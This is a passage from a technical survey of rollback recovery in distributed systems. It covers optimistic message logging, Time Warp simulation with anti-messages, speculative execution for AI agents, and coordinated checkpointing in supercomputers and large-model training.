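After its restart, P receives a new message and enters interval 6 for the second time. Suppose P also sent S a message during the first interval 6, and the network delivers it only now. This old message carries the number 6, as do the messages P sends from its new interval 6. If S accepts the old message, it becomes an orphan, but if it rejects everything numbered above 5, it also loses P's valid new messages.

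Strom and Yemini solved this by adding an *incarnation number*, which counts how many times a process has rolled back. The old interval becomes 0:6 and the new one 1:6, and P announces that incarnation 0 ended at interval 5. S can then discard the late message and accept the new ones. Johnson's theoretical model omits incarnation numbers, so the recovery procedure has to notify every process that some interval numbers are being reused.

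The announcement of the crash can also arrive late. Suppose Q has not received it and still has 0:6 in its vector when a message with 1:6 arrives. An ordinary merge would overwrite the old entry, which shows that Q is an orphan. Q must therefore keep a copy of the old entry or set the message aside until the announcement arrives.

### The maximum recoverable state

Johnson and Zwaenepoel proved that even if several processes crash together, each with gaps in its log, there is still a single most recent state to return to. The proof, as Johnson presents it, starts from what each process can recreate. An interval is *stable* if stable storage holds a checkpoint from that interval or an earlier one, together with every message the process received between that checkpoint and the start of the interval. Suppose Q has a checkpoint from interval 0 and has logged its second and third messages but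 not its first. Then none of its intervals 1 to 3 is stable. If Q saves a checkpoint during interval 3, that interval becomes stable immediately, but intervals 1 and 2 do not. A system state is *recoverable* if it is consistent and every process's interval in it is stable.

The rest of the proof follows the argument for the recovery line. Given two recoverable states from the same run, taking the later interval for each process produces another consistent state, which is also recoverable because each chosen interval was stable in the state it came from. Combining all the recoverable states in this way gives one that is at least as late as any other. At least one recoverable state always exists, because every process has a checkpoint of its initial state.

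This is the *maximum recoverable state*. Unlike the recovery line, it can include states between checkpoints, which processes reach by replay. In the example, it combines P's interval 5, Q's 3, R's 1 and S's 2, if the processes can recreate the intervals they need. According to Johnson, earlier optimistic methods always found a recoverable state, but not always the maximum one.

The maximum recoverable state never moves backwards, because new messages start new intervals without changing the vectors of old ones, and because the system keeps what is needed to restore it. Johnson's system can therefore release outputs from intervals up to this state, and delete checkpoints and messages older than those needed to restore it.

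Both rules assume that only crashes cause rollbacks. If P made a wrong decision in interval 3, the latest acceptable interval is 2, regardless of what is on disk. The vectors still identify the affected processes. S depends on P's interval 3, so it is now an orphan and returns to its interval 1, while Q and R return to their initial states. But the system may already have released outputs from the later intervals, or deleted the checkpoints that the processes need.

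### Recovery without waiting

Finding the maximum recoverable state is simple if every process stops and sends its records to one place. Much of the later research tried to avoid this stop. Strom and Yemini's protocol already let processes recover mostly on their own, but Smith and Johnson note in *Minimizing Timestamp Size for Completely Asynchronous Optimistic Recovery with Minimal Rollback* that a single failure could, in the worst case, make another process roll back an exponential number of times. This was because an orphan did not always roll back as soon as it had enough information to determine that it was an orphan.

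*How to Recover Efficiently and Asynchronously when Optimism Fails* (Damani and Garg, 1995) proposed a vector designed to remain usable after failures. Each entry has an interval number and a *version* number. A process starts a new incarnation after any rollback, but a new version only after its own crash. In the example, P's crash leads to three new incarnations, for P, Q and R, but only one new version.

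Counting versions is enough because every rollback starts with a crash. R's orphaned interval depends on Q's interval 4, which depends on P's lost interval 6, so R's vector already records the cause. A process that rolls back because another process crashed still has its own recovery records and can continue its numbering without reusing old numbers.

Damani and Garg's algorithm also keeps a history to recognise orphan states and obsolete messages, such as the late one from P. It tolerates multiple failures and does not assume that messages arrive in any particular order. Damani and Garg state that it restores the maximum recoverable state with the least possible rollback.

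Smith and Johnson raised several objections. The algorithm needs extra messages to announce failures and a reliable way to broadcast them. A process may have to wait if the only message available to it comes from a restarted process whose announcement has not arrived. An orphan also keeps working and sending messages until the announcement reaches it, and other processes may accept those messages even if the information needed to recognise the orphan is already available.

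Smith and Johnson's own protocol avoids all these problems but needs larger vectors, whose size grows with the total number of versions, which is the number of processes plus the number of crashes so far. With ten processes and thirty crashes, there are forty versions, whereas Damani and Garg's vector still has ten entries of two numbers each. Smith and Johnson also proved that no protocol with all these properties can have a slower-growing upper limit on vector size. If recovery isn't allowed to send its own messages, the program's ordinary messages have to include information about every crash.

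### Limiting who can revoke a message

Wang, Damani and Garg (1997), in *Distributed Recovery with K-Optimistic Logging*, shortened the vectors by having processes track only dependencies on states that a crash could still destroy. Once P's interval 3 is recoverable from stable storage, S can delete its entry for P. A message then carries one entry for each process whose failure could revoke it.

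*K-optimistic logging* limits each sent message to K dependency entries. If a message has more, the sender holds it back until enough of the intervals it depends on are safe. Setting K to 0 gives pessimistic logging, and setting it to the number of processes gives ordinary optimistic logging.

Suppose neither P's interval 6 nor Q's interval 4 is safe when Q sends its last message to R. The message depends on both intervals, so it has two entries. With K = 2, Q sends it immediately. With K = 1, Q waits until one interval is safe. If Q's interval becomes safe before P's, the message leaves with one entry, and P's crash still orphans R. With K = 0, P would have held back its message to Q, and neither Q nor R could have become an orphan.

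K therefore limits how many processes' crashes can revoke a message, but not how many processes a single crash can orphan. Even with K = 1, P could send messages to a hundred processes from interval 6, and a crash that lost that interval would orphan them all. Raising K reduces waiting during normal work but increases the risk of rollbacks.

Vectors shortened in this way are enough only for recovering from crashes. If P's wrong decision in interval 3 is discovered after S has deleted its entry for P, S's current vector no longer shows that S depends on that decision. A system that also undoes wrong decisions must keep all dependencies, even those on intervals that no crash can destroy.

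### Possible and actual influence

Like the happened-before relation, all of these methods track possible influence. Smith and Johnson make this a formal requirement. Their recovery protocol uses only the vector attached to a message and the identities of its sender and receiver, not the rest of the message, the processes' working data or their programs. The protocol can therefore protect any program that satisfies its assumptions, but it can't recognise a message that had no effect.

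Suppose Q's last message to R concerned a part that R does not sell, and R deleted it unread. R's vector still contains P's interval 6, so R has to roll back. It loses all the work it has done for other senders since then, because all its later intervals follow the one that the message started. Smith and Johnson require a protocol to discard a message only if the available information identifies it as an orphan, so R can keep the other messages and process them again.

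Which processes a rollback orphans also depends on what the recovery system counts as a process. On the V-System, several processes could run together as a *logical host*, which Johnson's recovery system treated as one process. A message to any of them therefore made them all dependent on its sender. *Optimistic Recovery in Multi-threaded Distributed Systems*, by Damani, Tarafdar and Garg, describes the same choice for threads. A recovery system can log the nondeterminism that threads cause inside a process, or it can treat each thread as a separate process. Treating threads separately can avoid rolling back threads that don't depend on a lost event, but the system has to track many more dependencies.

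### Undoing only what depends on an action

Message queues can also cause unnecessary rollback. Oguchi, Yuen and colleagues (2026) address this in *Fine-grained Causal Reversibility for Asynchronous Channel-based Programming*. They consider programs in the style of Go, a language in which processes communicate through channels, which are queues that several processes can share. They aim to help programmers debug by letting them move a program backwards from an error to its cause and then replay it, without disturbing unrelated work.

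In the example, two senders share a channel. One keeps sending 0 and the other keeps sending 1. A receiver divides 2 by each number and continues as long as the answer is 2, so a 0 causes a division-by-zero error. In the example run, the receiver takes a 1, one sender puts a 0 in the queue, and the other adds many more 1s behind it. The receiver then takes the 0.

To find the cause, a programmer wants to return to the point before the 0 was sent. If the debugger has to undo the channel's sends in strict reverse order, it must first undo all the later 1s, although their sender had nothing to do with the error. Oguchi and colleagues' model language, revGo, gives each message a unique key and uses the recorded histories to determine which messages depend on each other. Independent messages can swap places in the queue, so the debugger undoes only the receipt and sending of the 0.

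Oguchi and colleagues prove four main results about revGo:

- **Causal consistency.** If two runs start in the same state and end in the same state, they differ only in the order of independent actions and in actions that were done and then undone.
- **Causal safety and liveness.** The system can undo an action if every action that depends on it has been undone, and only then.
- **Soundness.** Reordering independent messages never leads to a combination of process states that the original program could not have reached. The queues may hold their messages in an order that would not have occurred with those process states.
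- **Minimality.** No shorter sequence of steps undoes the chosen action.

These results assume that channels can hold any number of messages, so a sender never has to wait. Real Go channels have limited capacity. When one is full, a sender must wait until a receiver removes a message, which creates a dependency that revGo does not track. The model also does not cover locks on shared variables. Each process and channel has to keep a history of its actions, and Oguchi and colleagues have yet to build a debugger based on revGo or measure how much overhead it would add.

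Within a process, revGo still treats every action as dependent on all earlier ones, so undoing the receipt of an ignored message also undoes everything the process did afterwards.

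## Time Warp and the cancelling of messages by anti-messages

*Time Warp* makes rollback a routine part of the work, whereas in the methods described so far, processes roll back because something has gone wrong. Each process runs without waiting for the others, and if it has worked too far ahead, it returns to an earlier state and cancels the messages it should not have sent. Jefferson's 1985 paper *Virtual Time* proposed this as a way to synchronize processes, with large simulations as one of its main uses. Some recent systems for AI agents also start work based on a guess and discard that work if the guess was wrong, but they don't need to cancel messages.

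### Why a late event spoils finished work

A *discrete-event simulation* represents the world as a series of events, such as vans arriving at depots, each at a point in simulated time. One event can schedule another, as when a van's departure from depot P at minute 25 schedules its arrival at depot Q at minute 30. A program on a single processor keeps a list of scheduled events and repeatedly carries out the earliest one.

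A designer can give each depot its own process so that the simulation uses many processors. P then schedules the arrival at Q by sending Q a message with a *virtual send time* of 25 and a *virtual receive time* of 30. *Virtual time* here means simulated time. The receive time, which Jefferson calls the message's *timestamp*, must be later than the send time. Each process has its own virtual clock, which shows the timestamp of the event it is carrying out, so one process can be well ahead of another.

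Suppose P gives its only free loading bay to a van that arrives at minute 25, and then receives a message about a van due at minute 20. The earlier van should have had the bay. Everything P has done since minute 20, and anything other depots have done as a result, may be wrong. Fujimoto (1990) calls this a *causality error*, because the future has affected the past.

P cannot avoid the error just by waiting for the next message, because it cannot tell whether one with an earlier timestamp is still on its way. *Conservative* methods make P wait until it is sure that no earlier message will come. They rely on *lookahead*, a guaranteed minimum delay before one process can affect another, such as the shortest possible journey time between two depots. Time Warp is *optimistic*. P processes whatever has arrived, in timestamp order, and corrects itself if an earlier message arrives later.

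### Rollback and anti-messages

A process keeps its recent states and the messages it has received, including those it has already processed, so it can correct itself. It also keeps an *anti-message* for every message it sends, identical to the message except for a minus sign. When a message and its anti-message meet in the same queue, both disappear.

When a late message arrives, the process does three things:

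1. It restores the last state it saved before the late message's timestamp.
2. It sends the anti-message for every message it has sent since that point in virtual time.
3. It works forward again, taking the late message in its proper place. It still has its other incoming messages, so nobody has to resend them.

What an anti-message does depends on what has happened to the original:

- **Not yet processed.** The original is still waiting in the receiver's queue. Both disappear, and the receiver does not roll back.
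- **Already processed.** The receiver rolls back to just before it processed the original, and both disappear. The receiver also sends anti-messages for anything it has sent since.
- **Not yet arrived.** The anti-message has overtaken the original. The receiver keeps it in the queue until the original arrives, and then both disappear.

Messages can therefore arrive in any order, as long as none gets lost. If an anti-message arrives before the message it cancels, it stays in the receiver's queue until that message arrives. In Strom and Yemini's optimistic logging, a receiver instead needs incarnation numbers to recognise a late message from an undone interval.

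The example below has three depots, P, Q and R, whose virtual clocks read 40, 50 and 60. P has processed events at 10, 25 and 40 when the message about the van due at 20 arrives. P restores its state from 10 and sends anti-messages for m1 and m4.

| Message | Sender and send time | Receiver and timestamp | Where the message is | Effect of the anti-message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | P, 25 | Q, 30 | Q has processed it | Q rolls back to before 30 and cancels m2 |
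| m2 | Q, 30 | R, 45 | R has processed it | R rolls back to before 45 and cancels m3 |
| m3 | R, 45 | P, 65 | In P's queue | Both disappear, and P does not roll back again |
| m4 | P, 40 | R, 70 | In the network | R keeps the anti-message until m4 arrives |

### Why the cascade has a limit

The rollbacks in the example return to virtual times 20, 30 and then 45, so each goes back less far than the one that caused it. This always holds, because a process that rolls back to virtual time t cancels only messages that it sent at t or later, and their timestamps are all later than t. Their receivers therefore return to times after t, even if the chain of messages leads back to the process where it started. According to Jefferson, at worst every process returns to the virtual time of the first rollback.

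Time Warp has this limit and the domino effect does not because Jefferson's processes save their state after every event. Undoing the receipt of a message therefore never undoes an earlier send. Timestamps alone do not explain the difference, since messages also arrive after they are sent in systems prone to the domino effect.

A process can save its state less often if it replays its events from an older saved state up to the rollback point, without resending their messages. As in message logging, this works only if the events are deterministic, which Jefferson requires.

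The limit applies to virtual time, not to the amount of work, so a message that arrives very late can still undo a great deal of it.

### Global virtual time

Saving every state and message would soon fill the memory, so the system uses *global virtual time* (GVT) to determine which ones it can delete. GVT is the minimum of all the virtual clocks and the virtual send times of all unprocessed messages, including those in transit.

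The example shows why GVT must include messages in transit. Suppose a fourth depot, S, sent the late message at virtual time 15, and S's clock has since reached 55. Just before the message arrives, the lowest of the four clocks reads 40. If the system kept only the latest of the states saved before 40, P could not go back to 20. The message in transit lowers GVT to 15, so P keeps its state from 10.

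No process can roll back to a time before GVT. Only a message or an anti-message can start a rollback, and every unprocessed message has a send time of at least GVT, so its timestamp is later than GVT. New messages come from processes whose clocks have reached at least GVT, and a rollback cancels only messages with timestamps later than the point it returns to. GVT therefore never decreases, although individual clocks can go backwards. Fujimoto instead defines GVT as the minimum timestamp of any unprocessed message or anti-message. Jefferson uses send times because, when memory runs short, his system can return an unprocessed message to its sender, and the sender then rolls back to the time it sent the message.

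GVT has several uses:

- **Memory.** Each process keeps one saved state from before GVT and can delete any older ones. Jefferson calls this *fossil collection*.
- **Outputs.** The system carries out an output command only when GVT has passed the command's timestamp. This is output commit, with GVT in place of a log on disk.
- **Errors.** A process that divides by zero may have done so only because it worked too far ahead, and a rollback may remove the error. The system reports it only once GVT has passed it.
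- **Global checkpoints.** Each process saves its state as it passes a chosen virtual time and discards the copy if it rolls back past that time. Once GVT has passed it, the saved states and the messages that cross it form a consistent global state.

The system cannot read all the clocks at one instant, so it estimates GVT while the processes keep working. Jefferson describes an algorithm whose result lies between the true GVT at the algorithm's start and at its end. The estimate is slightly out of date but safe, because a value that is too low only delays deletions and outputs. Mattern designed his snapshot algorithms partly to estimate GVT.

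### When cascades outrun useful work

Jefferson argued that discarded work should not count as overhead, because a process that did not work ahead would have spent the same time waiting. On this view, the only overhead is restoring states and sending anti-messages. He also conjectured that most messages arrive in time and that late ones are usually only a little late, but he had not yet tested this.

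The first argument depends on the processor being otherwise idle. If several processes share a processor, one that is far ahead can take processor time from one that is behind. Jefferson's scheduler therefore always runs the process furthest behind. Work done too early can also produce wrong messages, which give other processes more to undo.

*Warp Speed* (Barnes, Carothers and colleagues, 2013) reports that in an earlier test, Time Warp ran very efficiently with 16 simulated objects per task. With 8 per task on about 128,000 processor cores, there was too little parallel work, and a cascade of rollbacks reduced the event rate.

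*Lazy cancellation* reduces unnecessary cascades by delaying the anti-messages. After rolling back, P repeats its work and sends an anti-message only if the repeated work does not produce the same message as before. If the van still leaves for Q at 25 and arrives at 30, m1 is still correct, so P does not cancel it and Q does not roll back. If m1 was wrong, however, Q and R keep using it for longer.

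West (1988) applied a similar idea to states. If a process follows the same path after a rollback as before, it can skip ahead to the states it had already computed. This performed up to 38 per cent better than lazy cancellation. West also proposed postponing or ignoring a rollback when its data type allows a process to receive messages out of order. For example, two deposits into an account give the same balance in either order.

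Designers can also limit how far ahead processes work. Jefferson noted that slowing a process down enough would end its rollbacks, but would then delay all the other processes. Jefferson and Barnes (2017) describe a simulator in which each process runs optimistically by default. A process switches to conservative execution when it receives useful lookahead information, and switches back to optimistic execution when it can't proceed any further conservatively.

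### A run on nearly two million cores

In 2013, Barnes and colleagues tested Time Warp on Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They used PHOLD, a standard benchmark in which each event schedules one new event. In their runs, about 252 million simulated objects scheduled 90 per cent of events for themselves and 10 per cent for other objects chosen at random. Every run completed the same 33 trillion events.

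| Processor cores | Completed events per second | Share of executed events rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 5.2 billion | 0.8% |
| 131,072 | 24.9 billion | 1.8% |
| 786,432 | 189 billion | 4.5% |
| 1,966,080 | 504 billion | 7.0% |

The largest run took 65 seconds and rolled back 2.49 trillion events. Its event rate was by far the highest reported for a parallel discrete-event simulation at that time. With 60 times as many cores, the simulation ran 97 times as fast. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to the cores' fast cache memory, since each core had less data to handle.

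The benchmark's events do little except generate random numbers, so the rate does not predict the speed of a realistic model. But the share of rollbacks can be low in other models too. Barnes and colleagues cite a model of a computer network with 50 million nodes that ran at over 99 per cent efficiency on 16,384 cores.

Barnes and colleagues' simulator, ROSS, restores earlier states without having saved them. The programmer writes a reverse version of each event, which subtracts what the event added and winds back the random-number generator. Barnes and colleagues left open how to use this method to recover from crashes, because a processor can fail in the middle of an event.

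### Agents that work ahead on a guess

An AI agent usually waits for the result of one action before choosing the next. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 212 published runs of coding agents on long programming tasks and found that the average run spent 9,315 seconds (about 2.6 hours) inside tools such as compilers and test suites. An agent could use this time if something predicted its next action.

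*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) pairs a slow, authoritative *Actor* with a fast *Speculator*. In chess, while one player's model considers its move, the Speculator guesses three likely moves, and the other player starts working out a reply to each. If the real move matches a guess, the game continues with the reply already under way. Otherwise, the system discards all three replies.

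TomasuLLM predicts several steps ahead. One model drafts the agent's next action, and another predicts the result so that drafting can continue while the action is still running. Each drafted action runs in a *copy-on-write* sandbox, which shares the existing files but puts any changes in a private copy. The agent receives the result only after four checks:

- The agent has now chosen exactly this action.
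- Every file the action read is still the current version.
- The recorded result is complete and in the expected form.
- The action's effects can still be applied.

TomasuLLM commits results in the order of the agent's steps. Suppose a drafted action checks the syntax of a file, and the agent then edits that file. The check has read an old version, which is much like a Time Warp process missing an earlier message. The system discards the sandbox and runs the check again.

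This removes the need for anti-messages. In Time Warp, other processes may already have acted on a wrong message, so the sender has to send an anti-message to cancel it. In TomasuLLM, a wrong result has reached only the later drafted steps in the same chain, and the system can discard those along with their sandboxes. If only the predicted result was wrong, the system keeps the action's real result and discards only the steps it drafted from the prediction. The agent's context never contains a result that the system later withdraws.

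This isolation prevents others from using a result until it is final. If agents built on each other's provisional results, they would again need something like anti-messages, and a language model might not be able to disregard a message it had already read.

### Which actions have to wait

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) allows a system to run a step early, on a guess, only if the step meets at least one of three conditions: it has no side effects, repeating it leaves the same final state, or the system can hold back its effects until the guess is confirmed. A step that immediately sends an email or charges a card meets none of these conditions, so it must wait however likely the guess is to be right.

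For the steps that remain, Fareed weighs the money at stake. If P is the probability that the guess is useful, V the value of the time saved and C the cost of the extra computation, the expected value is

P × V − (1 − P) × C.

Suppose a step costs 2 cents and would save 10 seconds, each worth 1 cent. An operator who cares only about speed accepts any expected value of at least zero, so a one-in-six chance of saving the time is enough. An operator who cares only about cost requires an expected value of at least C, the step's 2-cent cost, and so needs a one-in-three chance. Fareed checked the rule on synthetic data. The formula covers wasted computation but not the harm done by a wrong email, so the three conditions come first.

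Ye and colleagues also restrict guesses to reversible actions and warn against speculatively deleting records or placing orders. But they count a refund or replacement as a possible repair. This is compensation rather than rollback, because the customer may already have acted on the wrong order.

They also tested one case in which guesses take effect immediately. A fast model adjusted an operating-system setting every second, and a slower model overwrote the fast model's choice every 10 to 15 seconds. With both models, the 95th-percentile response time averaged 38 milliseconds, compared with 54 for the slower model alone. Overwriting a bad guess corrects the setting but can't undo the delays the guess has already caused.

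TomasuLLM does not speculate on network sends, restarts of shared services, final submissions or commands whose inputs it cannot trace. It also does not run drafted edits early, even though a sandbox could easily discard them. An edit's content depends on what the agent has read, so a predicted edit would be invented text.

### Measured speed-ups

In five chess runs of 30 moves, Ye and colleagues' system guessed correctly 54.7 per cent of the time and saved 19.5 per cent of the running time on average. Their model of the method shows why the saving is smaller than the accuracy. If p is the chance that at least one guess is right, c the average duration of a real call and s that of a guess, the share of time saved over a long run is

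p/(1 + p) × c/(c + s).

Even with perfect, instant guesses, this comes to only half, because the method does not guess the next step while it waits for one it launched early. In theory, guessing several steps ahead would remove this limit. In tests on online shopping and web search, Ye and colleagues measured only how often the guesses were right, which was 22 to 38 per cent of calls for shopping and up to 46 per cent for web search.

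Yu and colleagues compared TomasuLLM with the same agent working one step at a time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average share of time in tools | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 35% | 1.31× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 | 40% | 1.35× |
| SWE-Marathon | 18 | 24% | 1.27× |

Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks reached a six-hour limit, so Yu and colleagues compared how long each version took to complete the same number of tool calls on those tasks. The speed-up ranged from 1.03 to 2.07 and depended mainly on how long the agent waited for tools. Tasks that spent less than 15 per cent of their time in tools averaged 1.07, and those that spent more than 40 per cent averaged 1.60. Short calls rarely benefit, because preparing and checking a drafted action usually takes 1 to 3 seconds.

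The system accepted 42 per cent of drafted actions, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it would break even at about 20 per cent. The faster runs need more hardware. The drafting models used nearly as much GPU time as the agent, and the sandboxes used 56 per cent more CPU time.

Yu and colleagues found no wrongly accepted results in a sample of 4,010 checks. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after an action had read it, and the system caught or blocked all of them. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 41.7 per cent of tasks both with and without speculation.

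## Why supercomputing settled on coordinated checkpoint and restart

Programs on large scientific machines usually use the simplest recovery method, in which all processes save together and, after any failure, all return to the last global checkpoint. Wang, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2005) described this method as widely used in supercomputers. Elnozahy and Plank (2004), in *Checkpointing for peta-scale systems*, wrote that checkpoint and restart had worked reasonably well for two decades for programs that run from a few hours to a few months.

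### One failure stops everyone

A typical scientific program divides a region, such as the atmosphere, into blocks and gives each process one block. In every time step, each process updates its block and sends its edge values to its neighbours, which need them for the next step. Suppose 10,000 processes form a 100 by 100 grid and take one second per step. If one process fails, its neighbours stop a second later and their neighbours a second after that, so the whole machine is idle in just over three minutes. If the processes also compute a total across the whole grid in every step, they all stop almost at once.

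Independent checkpoints gain little here. A process can't make its checkpoint smaller by choosing when to take it, because a block of the atmosphere takes up about the same space at every step. Checkpoints taken independently also rarely form a consistent global checkpoint. If P saves after step 10 and its neighbour Q after step 15, Q's checkpoint records the receipt of five messages that P's checkpoint does not record as sent. Coordination is easy because every process has received its neighbours' messages by the end of a step, so if they all save then, no messages are in transit.

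Message logging would let the surviving processes keep their work, but they would have to wait while the failed process repeated its own. The program would therefore finish sooner than after a full rollback only if replay ran faster than the original execution. A process that sends 100 megabytes a second and saves a checkpoint every two hours would also have to keep up to 720 gigabytes of messages. Logging can slow a program badly when messages are frequent, as it did in the tests of the LU program.

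*Hybrid protocols* reduce the log by coordinating checkpoints within groups of processes and logging only the messages between groups. If the 10,000 processes form 100 square groups, about 9 per cent of the links between neighbours cross a group boundary, and a failure rolls back only 1 per cent of the processes. The other groups still have to wait for the failed one to catch up. *Unified model for assessing checkpointing protocols at extreme-scale* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2014) uses a single mathematical model to compare coordinated checkpointing with various uncoordinated methods that log messages. Whether logging is worthwhile depends on how much it slows the program between failures and how much time it saves after them.

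### How often to save

Let C be the time needed to save a global checkpoint, M the mean time between failures and T the working time between saves. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure occurs on average once every M and undoes half an interval of work, so rollback costs a share T/(2M). The total loss is

L = C/T + T/(2M).

Lengthening T reduces the first cost and increases the second. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives

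T = √(2CM).

If saving takes 5 minutes and the machine fails every 24 hours on average, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take 4.2 per cent of the time, about 8 per cent in total. An interval twice or half as long raises the loss only to about 10 per cent, so a rough estimate of M, the mean time between failures, is good enough.

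The formula comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). Young assumed that failures are random and rare compared with saves, and that operators notice each failure at once. He admitted that real failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. On an IBM computer he knew, saving took 15 seconds and a job failed about every 15 hours, so the best interval was 21 minutes.

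*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) allowed for repeated failures, including failures during a restart. For C below 2M, it refined the formula to √(2CM) × [1 + ⅓√(C/(2M)) + C/(18M)] − C.

### What happens as machines grow

A machine with more parts fails more often. The table applies Daly's model to machines that take 5 minutes to save a checkpoint and 10 minutes to restart.

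| Mean time between failures | Young's interval | Daly's interval | Share of time spent on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 120 min | 117 min | 91% |
| 6 hours | 60 min | 57 min | 82% |
| 1 hour | 24 min | 21 min | 55% |
| 15 minutes | 12 min | 9 min | 20% |

Daly simulated the 24-hour, 6-hour and 15-minute cases, but not the one-hour case. His full model agreed closely with the simulations. The simpler model behind Young's formula worked well at 24 hours, began to lose accuracy at 6 hours and failed entirely at 15 minutes.

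Many researchers expected supercomputers to move down this table. Wang and colleagues warned that at several hundred thousand processors, designers could no longer assume that saves were short compared with the time between failures, that failures were independent or that coordination added almost no overhead. Cappello, in *Challenges in Fault-Tolerance for Peta-ExaScale systems and research opportunities*, noted that the failure rate per processor socket had not improved in ten years. If each socket fails once every 10,000 hours, a machine with 10,000 sockets fails about once an hour. Cappello projected that large systems could reach that rate as early as 2013 to 2016, before the arrival of exascale machines, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. *Fault Tolerance in Petascale/Exascale Systems* concluded that existing methods, however well optimised, did not suit the way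 large machines were developing.

These forecasts were bleak partly because they assumed that saving would be slow. At Young's interval, the loss is √(2C/M), so it depends only on the ratio of C to M. A machine that fails every 24 minutes and saves in 5 seconds loses the same 8 per cent of its time as one that fails every 24 hours and saves in 5 minutes. The formula leaves out restart time, which would also have to fall to keep the total loss the same.

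### Cheaper saves

*Multi-level checkpointing* makes most saves fast by using several kinds of storage. Processes save often to their own machine's memory or disk, less often to another machine, and only occasionally to the shared file system. If a program crashes but its machine survives, it can reload the local copy. If the machine is lost, a replacement loads the copy from the other machine. Only the much rarer failures that destroy both of these copies require the slow one in the file system. Each level therefore has its own C and M, and its own best interval.

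The processes still save together, so each level holds consistent global checkpoints. The main drawback is memory use, because many scientific programs already fill memory with their own data.

*Asynchronous saving* shortens the pause at each checkpoint. The processes stop only long enough to copy their state into a separate area of memory, and the system writes the copy to storage while they keep running.

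Large language model training now uses both methods. Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) process different data, combine the resulting corrections to the model's weights and then start the next step together. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested saving after every step on up to 16,384 GPUs. Ordinary saving stopped training for 7 to 13 seconds each time and cut its speed by more than half. Saving to memory took 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. Their own method stopped training for at most 0.04 seconds and slowed it by less than 0.9 per cent. It copies the state to ordinary memory and sends backups to other machines when the network would otherwise be idle. It also keeps each backup outside the group of machines that operators would remove together after a fault.

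*TierCheck* (2026) combines full copies with smaller records of what has changed since. After a failure, a process loads a full copy, applies the changes and repeats at most 50 steps. The systems it was compared with took longer to repeat lost steps alone than TierCheck took to recover fully from a software failure.

### Failures in large training runs

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives detailed figures for one production run on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Training ended abnormally about every 56 hours. During the longest phase, each save took about 18 seconds, so Young's formula gives an interval of 45 minutes, but the operators saved every 134 minutes. They lost an estimated 2.2 per cent of the time, when saving every 45 minutes would have lost about 1.3 per cent. Over the whole run, a failure undid 59 minutes of work on average, and loading the checkpoint and data at startup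 took another 33 minutes.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes much larger runs at Meta. The table compares them with Lablup's run and the longer of two production runs reported by Wan and colleagues. Some of the failure intervals are calculated from the reported rates, assuming eight GPUs per server at Meta.

| Run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Recovery | Share of time spent training |
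|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup | 504 | 56 hours | 33 min to load, plus 59 min of lost work | not given |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | about 12 hours, including planned restarts | at most 50 min | up to 97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | not given | 95–97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, projection | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 10 min | 44% |

Coordinated restart has therefore remained in use despite failure rates that once looked threatening. At 100,000 GPUs, the main problem is how long a restart takes. Setting up the connections between GPUs took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. *FFTrainer* (2025) notes that processes cannot load their checkpoints until these connections are ready, so the loading time is added to the connection time.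 *GoCkpt* (2025) likewise identifies the overhead of each save and load, rather than the choice of checkpoint interval, as the fundamental bottleneck.

The 44 per cent figure is uncertain. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes, not every 18, and a 10-minute restart would leave about 80 per cent of the time for training. But the calculation includes only the restart time, not the work lost since the last checkpoint.

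Spare machines can shorten restarts. Wan and colleagues keep a few ready, about four for a job on 1,024 machines, and replace failed machines without rescheduling the whole job. *PHOENIX* (2026) measured recovery times on 64 machines and combined them with two simulated failures. Swapping in a replacement took about 30 seconds. An ordinary restart took 150 seconds, and the job then had to repeat the lost steps. After one of the failures, it had to repeat 2,366 steps, or about 82 minutes of training.

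Salpekar and colleagues avoid rolling back most of the machine. They divide the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue. When the group is ready to return, it copies the current state from a healthy group while the others run the next training step. It contributes a correction of zero to that step, receives the combined correction and ends up with the same model as the others.

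This resembles a hybrid protocol, but the failed group needs no message log because other groups hold the same state. The healthy groups also don't have to wait for the failed one, since training can continue on less data. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, repeated failures caused some fluctuation but didn't noticeably reduce the final model's quality.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that this raises the useful share from 44 to 80 per cent, based on one short test with 98,000 GPUs. Their calculation assumes a total stall of three minutes per failure, but in the test training stopped for about three minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. With those times, the estimate falls to about 72 per cent. They have since found ways to remove about 90 seconds of the stall but have not repeated the test.

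A training run may also have to roll back when a faulty GPU computes wrong values without stopping. The next exchange spreads those values to every process. At Meta, 37 interruptions of this kind came from seven servers, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. Copying the state of a healthy group doesn't help if that group has already received the wrong values, so the operators then need a global checkpoint from before the error.

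### What the choice depends on

Coordinated restart suits these programs because a single organisation controls all the processes. It can make them save at the same moment and discard a healthy process's work without anyone's permission. The processes also share one task, so work a healthy process keeps has little value while the failed one is missing.

The regular steps also help because they provide moments when no messages are in transit. They already make all the processes wait for each other, so a coordinated save adds little waiting. If processes worked at their own pace, every save would either delay them or require a method such as Chandy and Lamport's.

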